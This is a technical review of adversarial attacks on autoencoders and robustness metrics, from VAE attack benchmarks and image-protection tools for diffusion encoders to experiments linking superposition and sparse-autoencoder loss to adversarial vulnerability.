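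The kitten attack is targeted, since the attacker wants the reconstruction to match a chosen image xₜ. An untargeted attacker only wants to spoil the reconstruction. Either attacker can work on the output or on the code. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and δ for the perturbation, the usual objectives are:

| Goal | In the output space | In the code space |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards xₜ | minimise Δ(D(E(x+δ)), xₜ) + C‖δ‖ | minimise Δ(E(x+δ), E(xₜ)) + C‖δ‖ |
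| Distort | maximise Δ(D(E(x+δ)), D(E(x))) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | maximise Δ(E(x+δ), E(x)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |

Δ is a distance, often the ℓ2 distance for images and the KL divergence for the codes of a VAE. The constant C sets how heavily the attack penalizes changes to the input, but it is not a perturbation budget, so two models attacked with the same C can end up with perturbations of different sizes.

Attacking the code takes less computation because the attacker doesn't have to run the decoder. Kos and colleagues needed 236 seconds to make 1,000 adversarial MNIST digits by attacking the code and 734 seconds by attacking the output. But the distance between codes is only a proxy for the distance between images, and how good a proxy it is depends on the decoder.

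### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) first attacked the output, but only managed to blur the reconstruction. They then attacked the latent code, using 25 pairs of original and target images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. They ran the attack on each pair at 100 values of C and recorded how much the input had changed and how close the reconstruction was to the target.

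They found that the reconstruction moved toward the target's almost linearly as the change to the input grew, until the two matched. They had hoped to find a point where a small extra change would suddenly produce the match. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions.

Tabacof and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on classifiers. The probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly, but its logit rose roughly in a straight line. The classifier's response was therefore as gradual as the autoencoder's until the softmax turned it into a sudden change. An autoencoder has no final softmax, which is partly why it looks so much harder to attack.

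Kos and colleagues used a classifier to give each attack a yes-or-no outcome. They trained it on the codes, then fed each attacked reconstruction back through the encoder and used the classifier to predict the digit from the resulting code. They defined one ASR as the share of attacks where the predicted digit differs from the original, and another as the share where it matches the target.

One attack would have looked excellent without the judge. When Kos and colleagues optimised the perturbation directly against the classifier, the classifier predicted the target class for nearly 100% of MNIST images, but many of the reconstructions were not the target digit. When the target was 4, the judge identified none of the reconstructions as a 4.

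But the judge also seems to have made mistakes. In one experiment, the attack steered each digit towards the code of one particular 8, and the targeted ASR was 0% for all nine starting digits. When the attack aimed at the average code of all training 8s instead, the rate ranged from 12% to 100%. In the first experiment, the judge classified every image as a changed digit except the 0s, none of which it classified as changed. We would expect this if the attack worked every time and the judge misclassified the reconstructed 8 as a 0.

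Kos and colleagues also looked at the SVHN reconstructions. About 85 of 100 were convincing zeros after the attack on the code, compared with about 5 after the attack on the output. The code attack's perturbations were somewhat larger, with a mean ℓ2 size of 2.80 rather than 2.36, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The two attacks did equally well on MNIST, and the output attack did better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A tester who runs only one of these attacks could therefore rank two models wrongly.

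### The area under the distortion curve

A judge of this kind needs labelled data, and it accepts any zero as a success even if it looks nothing like the chosen target. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a measure with no success criterion at all. It summarises the whole trade-off between altering the input and approaching the target. For one pair of images, each attack gives a point with these coordinates:

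input distortion = ‖δ‖ / ‖x − xₜ‖

remaining distance = (‖rₐ − xₜ‖ − ‖rₜ − xₜ‖) / (‖rₓ − xₜ‖ − ‖rₜ − xₜ‖)

where rₐ, rₓ and rₜ are the reconstructions of the attacked image, the original and the target, and all distances are ℓ2. An input distortion of 1 is as large as the whole difference between the two images, so the attacker could simply submit the target. A remaining distance of 0 means that the attack came as close to the target as the autoencoder's own reconstruction of it does.

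Varying C traces out a curve, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measure resistance by the area under it, which they call the AUDDC (area under the distortion–distortion curve). A larger area means more resistance. For example, if the remaining distance falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the input distortion rises from 0 to 0.4, and then stays at 0, the area is 0.2. If the line instead reaches 0 at a distortion of 0.8, the area is 0.4.

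They compared a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its output in steps. DRAW took either 1 or 16 steps, with or without an attention mechanism that restricts each step to a small window of the image. Every model had a small-code and a large-code version. For each dataset they drew 20 pairs of test images, used the same pairs for every model, and attacked at 51 values of C. Because VAEs sample randomly, each point is an average over 128 attacks. The table gives the AUDDC multiplied by 100.

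| Model | Code attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Output attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 | 19 | 31 | 35 | 19 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 | 18 | 28 | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 | 9 | 21 | 38 | 13 | 31 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 35 | 27 | 36 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 74 | 81 | 29 | 21 | 29 |
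| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 | 96 | 97 | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| All models | 47 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 22 | 31 |

No attack reproduced the target well without visibly altering the input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues had expected SVHN to be harder to attack than MNIST because its images are more varied, but it was the easiest of the three datasets. They suggest that MNIST's small images give the attacker fewer values to change. They also call CelebA the hardest, but their averages, where a higher score means harder to attack, only partly support this. Under the code attack, CelebA scores 49 and MNIST 47, a difference within the margin of error. Under the output attack, CelebA scores well below MNIST. Over both attacks together, MNIST scores 47 and CelebA 40.

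They conclude from averages over the two attacks that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works better. Averaged over the datasets, the 16-step DRAW without attention scores 75 under the code attack but 26 under the output attack, while the plain fully connected VAE scores 25 and 27. Against the better attack, the 16-step model without attention is therefore barely more resistant than the plain VAE. The 16-step model with attention scores 47 against the better attack, compared with 33 for the 1-step version.

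Even that 47 may be too high. An attacker can always submit a blend of the original and the target. If the autoencoder reconstructs blends faithfully, its output approaches the target at the same rate as the input does, which gives a diagonal line and an area of about 50. The code attack's area of 95 on the 16-step DRAW with attention is probably much worse than blending would achieve, which looks like another sign that the attack failed. The output attack's area of 69 on MNIST raises the same doubt.

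Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that better autoencoders resist attacks better, a correlation that does not hold for classifiers. This may be true of the models they tested, but if the 16-step DRAW models were also the best at reconstruction, the correlation would partly come from the code attack working badly on them.

### How clean reconstruction error changes the verdict

An ordinary success rate needs a threshold, and the obvious choice is a threshold on reconstruction error. Suppose that, on a typical image, an attack raises the mean squared error between the output and the unaltered image from 0.01 to 0.05 for autoencoder A and from 0.06 to 0.07 for autoencoder B.

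| The attack succeeds if the error | A: 0.01 → 0.05 | B: 0.06 → 0.07 | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds 0.055 | fails | succeeds | A |
| rises by more than 0.03 | succeeds (by 0.04) | fails (by 0.01) | B |
| more than doubles | succeeds (5 times) | fails (1.17 times) | B |

If every image behaved like this, each autoencoder would have an ASR of either 0% or 100%, depending on the criterion. The first criterion counts every attack on B as a success, but B's error exceeds 0.055 even without an attack, so its no-attack baseline is already 100%. B does better on the other two criteria because its error is high to begin with, yet A's reconstruction under attack is still closer to the original than B's is without an attack.

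For a user who needs a faithful copy, A is the better choice at this budget. The rise in error does not determine how far an attacker can push the output, so that needs a different measurement. The root-mean-square error rises from 0.10 to 0.22 for A and from 0.24 to 0.26 for B. By the triangle inequality, A's output moved between 0.12 and 0.32, and B's moved between 0.02 and 0.51. B's attacker may have replaced one bad reconstruction with a very different one that is about equally bad.

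The limiting case is a constant decoder, which returns the same image for every code and so has an ASR of zero under any criterion based on output change. The AUDDC is no more useful here, because the reconstructions rₓ and rₜ are the same image and the remaining distance becomes zero divided by zero.

Training can push a VAE towards this limit. When β is very large, the easiest way to lower the loss is to give every image the same code distribution, p(z), which makes the KL term zero. The code then carries no information about the input, and the decoder can do little better than return an average image.

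The mathematics of certified robustness has the same blind spot. A VAE's output varies even without an attack, because the code is random. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) therefore defines robustness with a chosen margin r, and asks whether the output probably stays within r of where it should be. If r only just covers the model's own randomness, the guaranteed perturbation size is zero. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) gives a lower bound for an encoder with a fixed standard deviation σ:

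P(output change ≤ r) ≥ 1 − a²(b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²) / r²

The constants b and a limit how much the encoder and the decoder, respectively, can stretch distances. With a = b = 1, ‖δ‖ = 1, ‖σ‖ = 0.5 and r = 4, the output stays within the margin with at least 87.5% probability. A constant decoder has a = 0, so the bound is 100% for every r. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reconstruction.

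### Regularised autoencoders

This problem arises whenever a defence works by smoothing the code. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) trained VAEs with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between code values (the β-TCVAE, or TC-VAE). The penalty makes the codes of different images overlap more, so a small change in the code should cause only a small change in the output. It also makes reconstructions worse.

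In one of their examples, the attacker alters a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman to make the model reconstruct the editor Anna Wintour. An ordinary VAE's output looks substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output doesn't look like Wintour, but it is also a poor reconstruction of Jackman. The targeted attack failed on the β-TCVAE, but the result would have satisfied an untargeted attacker, who only wants to spoil the reconstruction. Willetts and colleagues therefore built the Seatbelt-VAE, which applies the penalty to a hierarchy of several code layers, and its output still looks like Jackman.

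Their results also depend heavily on which quantity is measured. At the strongest penalties, the attacker's remaining loss in code space grew by a factor of about ten million for the Seatbelt-VAE, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image only doubled. A KL divergence between codes is hard to compare across models because each model has its own scale. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²), so the same shift of the mean produces a divergence 100 times as large when σ is a tenth as large.

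Willetts and colleagues checked the ℓ2 distance between attacked outputs and targets, and report that worse reconstruction does not explain why the attacks became less effective. They also ran a more convincing test that brings back a natural threshold. They trained classifiers on the reconstructions and measured accuracy before and after an attack on the VAE's code. The figures below are for a convolutional classifier, and the last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

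| Dataset | Autoencoder | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VAE | 67% | 13% | 81% |
| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 64% | 36% | 44% |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 67% | 41% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 44% | 7% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 41% | 34% | 17% |

Clean accuracy differs by at most three points within each dataset, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the regularised models' lead. But the attack targeted the latent code without using the classifier's gradient, and it fixed the penalty weight C instead of the perturbation budget. An attack optimised against the autoencoder and classifier together would probably do more damage, and perhaps not equally to all three models.

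### ALMA and ill-conditioned layers

Attacks on autoencoders can also fail because they lack a usable gradient, as they did on distilled classifiers. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) attribute this to ill-conditioned layers. They first named their attack ALMA (Aggregated Lipschitz Maximization Attack) and renamed it GRILL in a later version of the paper.

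A layer's weight matrix stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it in others. The matrix's singular values are the scaling factors, and the layer is ill-conditioned when the largest is many times the smallest. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of this matrix, which scales the gradient by the same factors. A signal that passes through three layers in directions with a singular value of 0.01 becomes a million times weaker. Some loss is unavoidable in an autoencoder, because an encoder that maps an image to a smaller code has to discard some directions altogether.

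In a purely linear network, a tiny gradient is accurate, because a direction with a singular value near zero has almost no effect on the output. The gradient is misleading when the network is nonlinear enough that a direction with little effect near the original image has a large effect further out but still within the budget. The weights alone are not enough to tell which is the case, and showing that the gradient was misleading requires an attack that finds more damage.

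ALMA adds up distances measured at every layer. Let Δₖ be the distance between the activations of the clean and the attacked image after layer k, and Δ_out the distance between the two reconstructions. The attacker maximises

L = Δ_out · Σₖ Δₖ

whose gradient is

∇L = (Σₖ Δₖ) · ∇Δ_out + Δ_out · Σₖ ∇Δₖ

Even if ∇Δ_out nearly vanishes while passing back through the decoder, the second term still gives the attacker a direction, because the gradient from an early layer passes through fewer matrices. The factor Δ_out keeps the search aimed at damaging the final image. In the later version's tests, maximising the plain sum of the Δₖ without this factor made the attack weaker.

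The goal of the original experiments was to find one universal perturbation, within an ℓ∞ budget, that damages the reconstructions of 2,000 images. The experiments covered a β-VAE, a TC-VAE, NVAE (which has many layers of codes) and DiffAE (which decodes with a diffusion model). The table compares the mean output damage under ALMA with that under the strongest earlier attack.

| Autoencoder | Training data | Budget | Strongest earlier attack | ALMA | Increase |
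|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | CelebA | 0.07 | 9.08 | 12.75 | 40% |
| TC-VAE | CelebA | 0.07 | 9.61 | 11.61 | 21% |
| NVAE | CelebA | 0.05 | 35.64 | 60.10 | 69% |
| DiffAE | FFHQ (faces) | 0.33 | 89.04 | 99.94 | 12% |

(The paper reports 22.98% for the TC-VAE, but its means give 20.8%.) On NVAE, the earlier attacks did only 59% as much damage as ALMA. ALMA also reverses the order of the β-VAE and the TC-VAE. The strongest earlier attack on each model does slightly more damage to the TC-VAE, but ALMA does more to the β-VAE.

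Two features of the design make the gains harder to interpret. Attacking NVAE and DiffAE in full required too much computation, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked only the encoders and included no output attack among the baselines for those models. The choice of distance also mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. On NVAE, switching the ordinary code attack from ℓ2 to a symmetric KL divergence raised the damage from 8.17 to 35.64. On DiffAE, ALMA with ℓ2 reached 52.96, while the ordinary code attack with cosine distance reached 89.04.

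The later version reports revised gains, with almost none on the β-VAE or on a masked autoencoder (a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image), up to 12.66% on the TC-VAE, 14% to 16% on DiffAE and 38% to 57% on NVAE. The reversal between the β-VAE and the TC-VAE may therefore not hold up. The NVAE result looks firmer and fits with earlier doubts. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had already attacked NVAE through its upper code layers alone and questioned whether hierarchical models are robust.

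The gains are larger when the model has a defence. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) proposes a defence that corrects the code after encoding, using random sampling to move it towards codes that fit the input better. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues report that, against models with this kind of defence, their adaptive attacks do 102% more damage than the strongest earlier attack on NVAE and 78% more on the β-VAE, but again show no gain on the masked autoencoder. The β-VAE's earlier robustness figures therefore seem about right for the undefended model but much too optimistic for the defended one.

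### Autoencoders inside image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain a variational autoencoder. A latent diffusion model encodes an image into a smaller code, generates or edits in that form, and decodes the result. The person attacking the encoder is often the owner of a photograph, who perturbs it before publishing so that nobody can edit it with AI. The owner therefore wants the attack to have a high success rate.

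*BlurGuard* (2025) describes the two methods of PhotoGuard, an early tool of this kind. One disturbs the code that the encoder produces, and the other hinders the diffusion process. *DIA* (2025) traces both approaches through later tools. These approaches have no natural threshold for success, because the owner succeeds if the edited picture looks wrong enough to be useless, and somebody has to judge that.

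Clean reconstruction also matters here, because an encoder could resist protective perturbations by blurring everything, which would make it unsuitable for generating images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on 100,000 images to make it more robust. It tests reconstruction on 5,000 ordinary images from MS-COCO and 50,000 from ImageNet, as well as robustness to perturbations from PhotoGuard and two similar tools, Mist and Glaze.

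People who want to edit a protected image can also adapt. *CAT* (2025) describes IMPRESS, which tries to remove the perturbation by altering the protected image to reduce the difference between it and its reconstruction. Others can replace the encoder. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) trains a replacement whose codes for noisy images match the original encoder's codes for clean ones. If a protection fails against the replacement, its success rate against the original encoder does not hold for image editing in general.

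*VOID* (2026) tests its protection against an editor who fine-tunes the whole pipeline, including the encoder and decoder, to reconstruct the protected image. The optimisation stalled for more than 70 steps because of unstable gradients. This alone is weak evidence of protection, since a different loss might fix the stall. *VOID* also tests a loss with an added KL term to pull the codes back towards the standard Gaussian. The optimisation then converged faster, but the edited images were still severely blurred. This is better evidence, although it covers only two versions of one attack, and whether the protection succeeded still depends on how much blur an editor would accept.

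## Feature sparsity and reconstruction loss in the superposition experiments

The autoencoders in the superposition experiments, unlike NVAE and DiffAE, are small enough for someone to trace by hand how a perturbation reaches the output. Their inputs are lists of random numbers, and one weight matrix largely determines what an attacker can do to them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built them in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and noticed that networks with more superposition were also easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Much of their evidence comes from comparing models trained and tested on different data.

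### Superposition and interference

A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap.

The toy autoencoder takes a vector x, where xᵢ is the value of feature i. A matrix W compresses it into m hidden values, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

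h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying out gives the readout of that feature:

x̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is approximately the feature's value, because ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1 for a feature the network has learned. The sum is the interference from the other features. Each one that is present adds its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and feature i's.

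When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on five equally important, rarely present features, the directions representing the features formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 0.8 and the rest are absent, the five sums before the ReLU are 0.80, 0.25, −0.65, −0.65 and 0.25. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias suppresses the false 0.25s. The bias also lowers the true value, but the network compensates with slightly longer directions. When several features are present at once, their interference adds up and the bias no longer separates true values from false ones. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse. When features are dense, the same kind of network represents only as many features as it has dimensions.

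The simplest case is an antipodal pair, two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both readouts are exact when only one feature is present. If both features have the value 1, the hidden value is zero and so are both readouts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how much recovery depends on the decoder. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while a linear decoder always misses at least half.

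An attacker creates interference on purpose. The most effective perturbation of ℓ2 size ε against feature i is

δ = ε · (WᵀW)ᵢ / ‖(WᵀW)ᵢ‖

where (WᵀW)ᵢ is the list of overlaps between feature i and every feature, itself included. In the pentagon, a perturbation of size 0.1 raises feature 1 by 0.063, raises its neighbours by 0.020 each and lowers the other two by 0.051 each. The readout of feature 1 then moves by 0.16. Without superposition, it would move by 0.10.

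In general, the readout moves by ε‖(WᵀW)ᵢ‖ if its ReLU is active. When all the directions have length 1, the square of this norm is Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², which equals 1 when nothing overlaps, 2 in an antipodal pair and 2.5 in the pentagon. These values are also the number of features per dimension in each case. So at a fixed ε, the squared error an attacker can cause in one feature is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

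### Thirty models and two attacks

Gorton and Lewis used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units, with mean squared error as the loss. They trained 30 models on data whose feature density ran from 1.0, where every feature is present in every input, down to 0.1. They measured superposition by features per dimension, the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. Each learned feature adds about 1 to that sum, so a result above 1 indicates superposition, and the ceiling is about 5. (Their printed formula divides by n, which is their symbol for the 100 features. This looks like a slip, since the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

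Both papers set ε to 10% of the average ℓ2 norm of the inputs, but their attacks differ. Elhage and colleagues first tried gradient descent, which worked badly on very sparse inputs, where the output ReLUs are at zero 99% of the time. They attributed this to masked gradients, so they computed the optimal perturbation for each feature from the formula above and kept the one that harmed the model most. Gorton and Lewis repeated this analytic attack but objected that the perturbation that most changes one output can do little to raise the squared error over all 100. Their main results use a gradient attack that adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step of size ε along the gradient. The noise activates some of the ReLUs. It also helps when the reconstruction is perfect, because the gradient of the squared error is then zero.

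Both attacks give only lower bounds on the damage, and keeping the worse result of the two for each input would have tightened them.

The papers report relative vulnerability, which is how many times more vulnerable a model is than one without superposition. Gorton and Lewis use the model at density 1.0 as this reference. The experiments don't classify attacks as successes or failures, and the papers report no ASR.

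Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed in the original experiment. In the replication with the analytic attack, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with features per dimension. Vulnerability to the gradient attack also rose with sparsity, except for a sharp dip as the models moved into antipodal pairs, even though they had no less superposition than before. Superposition begins at a density of about 0.6, and the models then stay on a plateau of antipodal pairs until the density falls to about 0.25.

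Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. The ReLUs may be part of the reason. A perturbation of size 0.1 can move the hidden value of an antipodal pair by 0.14, but only one of the two outputs is active, so the total change in the output is also 0.14. If both were active, it would be 0.20. A less regular arrangement with the same number of features per dimension isn't guaranteed to limit the change in this way. Whatever the reason, the number of features per dimension doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable a model is.

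### Changing the sparsity changes the test

Each of the 30 models receives inputs with a different density. The experiment uses sparsity to control superposition, but sparsity also changes the attacker's budget, the clean loss and the number of active ReLUs.

If a feature that is present takes a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the original experiment, the average square of that value is 1/3. With 100 features and density p, the expected squared norm of an input is therefore 100p/3. The norm is about 5.8 at density 1.0 and 1.8 at density 0.1, which makes the attack budget ε about 0.58 and 0.18. The budget against the sparsest model is less than a third of the budget against the reference model.

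Clean loss also falls as features become sparser. At density 1.0, a network with 20 hidden units can do little better than reproduce 20 features and output the average value, 0.5, for the other 80. Each of those 80 has a variance of 1/12, so the squared error totals about 6.7 per input. At density 0.1, a feature's variance is only 0.031, and storing 40 features in antipodal pairs would be enough to reduce the total to about 1.9. An attack with a budget of 0.18 would have to add more than 5 to the sparse model's loss to raise it to the dense model's loss under attack. A plain ratio of the losses under attack would therefore probably show vulnerability falling with sparsity. Since the reported score rises, it presumably uses the increase in loss or some other normalised quantity, but Gorton and Lewis do not state whether they subtract the clean loss. That choice can reverse which model appears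 more vulnerable, as with the two autoencoders whose errors rose from 0.01 and 0.06.

The table shows how much the answer can change even for one feature. It compares a model at density 1.0 without superposition to a model at density 0.1 with five features per dimension, the maximum when feature directions have length 1. It assumes that the features share the space evenly and that the attacked feature's ReLU is active.

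| Effect of the best attack on one feature | Density 1.0 | Density 0.1 | Sparse model relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.31 times |
| Change in the readout | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.69 times |
| Squared error | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.48 times |
| Squared error divided by ε² | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5 times |
| Squared error divided by the feature's variance | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 times |

The sparse model is half as vulnerable as the dense model in raw error, but five times as vulnerable per unit of budget. Dividing by the variance, as Shi and colleagues do when they score the recovery of a feature, makes the two models nearly equal. A real score covers all 100 features, which favours the dense model because the same perturbation also moves the other readouts more in the sparse model. Their combined squared error before the ReLUs is 0.80 in the sparse model and 0.33 in the dense model. The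 published rise could therefore still appear in raw error, but its size depends heavily on the normalisation.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the data changes, but argue that this should bias the result against their finding. When fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs pass gradients, so sparse models should look more robust and the experiment should underestimate the effect of superposition.

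That holds for the ReLUs, which lower the measured vulnerability of sparse models in two ways. A ReLU that stays closed throughout the budget blocks the attack, and a single gradient step can miss one that would open farther from the input. The shrinking budget also lowers measured vulnerability if the score uses raw error. But if the score divides by clean loss or by the features' variance, the denominator shrinks as density falls, which makes sparse models look more vulnerable. The reply supports the direction of the trend more than its steepness.

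The most direct test would change the amount of superposition while keeping the data the same. Elhage and colleagues mention that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition from these toy models but raises the loss. Another method is to train networks with 20, 40 and 100 hidden units at the same density. With 100 units for 100 features, no features have to overlap. Both methods keep the inputs and ε the same, although the clean loss still needs to be subtracted.

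A check that takes less compute would reuse the existing models. Testing each of the 30 models on inputs of all 30 densities would give a 30-by-30 grid, with the published curve as its diagonal. Each cell should record how much loss the attack adds at several absolute budgets and how much random noise of the same size adds. If noise also adds a lot of loss, the model is sensitive to perturbations in general, whereas a larger increase from the attack than from noise would point to the coordinated interference that the theory predicts.

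### Adversarial training as a cross-check

Gorton and Lewis also trained a second set of models over the same densities, with half the loss from clean inputs and half from inputs altered by an attack. By default, this was the attack that uses noise and a single gradient step. The standard and adversarially trained models can be compared at each density with the same input distribution and the same ε.

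The adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair examined most closely, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. The trend across sparsities also reappeared among the adversarially trained models. These results address the objection about the data fairly well, at least for the claim that training against attacks reduces superposition.

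The adversarial training result is weaker evidence that less superposition causes robustness, because adversarial training may change other things too. The trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They were also tested with the kind of attack they had trained on, a single gradient step, and might do worse against a longer search. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial training with the analytic attack on a random feature. This reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when attacks were as large as 80% of the input norm.

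In a later replication, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained the same kind of network at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 to find out what adversarial training removes. At each sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the standard one. A feature counts as dropped when its direction has shrunk below a length of 0.01. The features that the adversarially trained network kept tended to form antipodal pairs, which is consistent with the dip in vulnerability.

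Elimadi then made some features easier to disturb by multiplying the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsities, while standard training dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. The attack budget, ε, nearly guarantees that adversarial training will drop the small features. At a sparsity of 0.90, an input contains about three large features, each between 5.4 and 6, so its norm is around 10 and ε is around 1. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake it with a fraction of the budget. A network trained under this attack therefore gains almost nothing by storing it. Testing features with a range of sizes between 0.2 and 6 would have shown how small a feature must be before adversarial training drops it.

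Elimadi's code also generates the data differently, treating a feature as present only if its random value exceeds the sparsity, so at a sparsity of 0.90 every present value lies between 0.9 and 1. Before any rescaling, this makes ε about 0.30, compared with 0.18 for values spread between 0 and 1. Budgets described as "10% of the mean norm at 90% sparsity" can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 between experiments.

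### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet18

Superposition in a real network can't be measured directly because the network's true features are unknown. For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction loss of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy. They trained SAEs on the activations after each of the four stages of ResNet18, using versions of the network that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. Each SAE had eight times as many code units as the activation had values. Some SAEs used a penalty to keep the code sparse, and others kept only the k largest units.

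At the same sparsity, including when k was fixed, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that those networks have less superposition. When a network has more features in superposition, the SAE has to model more features, more of them are active at once, and their overlap makes it harder to tell which are present. They could not think of any other property of robust networks that would lower the loss.

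They also counted how many code units attacks switch on. The table gives the mean L0 over 100,000 images per condition.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD raises L0 by a factor of 2.8, whereas FGSM raises it by 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a multi-step attack can exploit interference that has built up over the earlier layers. (A plotting bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images in the original figure. They corrected it in September 2025, and the account here follows the corrected version.)

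Superposition predicts this kind of increase, but so do simpler explanations. An SAE whose code units have fixed thresholds will show more active units whenever the activations get larger, and PGD may well push the last-stage activations into a range that was rare in its training data. Random noise of the same size, or clean images with unusually large activations, would have been a useful control. FGSM adds almost no active units in the last stage, but this result is hard to interpret because the L0 counts are reported without attack success rates (ASR), which they can't replace. If FGSM changed the predicted label on many of these images, a successful attack doesn't need the extra units. If it rarely changed the label, the contrast with PGD may reflect little more than attack strength.

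### Matched sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small

Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) extended the result to a language model in a more tightly controlled comparison. Elimadi continued training one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, once normally and six times with adversarial training at different strengths. The attack takes ten PGD steps on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, so it measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in those vectors and doesn't produce text that a user could type.

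The robustness score is the loss under attack minus the clean loss, which avoids the ambiguity in the toy experiments. It was 1.642 nats for the normally trained model and 0.362 for the most robust one that passed Elimadi's checks. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural.) One of those checks, for masked gradients, requires the one-step and ten-step attacks to give losses within 0.10 nats of each other, and two adversarially trained models failed it. Passing is only weak evidence that a model's gradients aren't masked, because masking can stall both attacks.

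The two SAEs had the same design, with 12,288 code units for 768 activation values and an average of 32 active units per token, and they trained on the same amount of text. Over three training runs each, the mean squared error was 1.1293 for the robust model and 1.1601 for the standard one, or 2.65% lower for the robust model. The runs varied so little that chance in SAE training is unlikely to explain the difference. The size of the difference again depends on the scale. In the normalised units used for training the SAEs, the losses for one pair of runs were 0.0768 and 0.0877, a difference of 12%.

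Across the seven models, reconstruction error mostly fell as robustness rose, the same direction as in the ResNet18 result. Two models trained on a second text collection gave the same ordering. The change in error was small compared with the change in robustness. The loss that the attack adds fell by 78%, while the SAE's error fell by less than 3%.

### Why SAE loss is only a proxy

Gorton and Lewis could not think of an alternative explanation, but Elimadi's data suggest a possible one. In the more robust models, the variance of the activations was concentrated in fewer directions, which makes activations easier to reconstruct whether or not any features overlap. Elimadi takes this concentration as confirmation that robust representations are simpler, since measuring it doesn't require an SAE.

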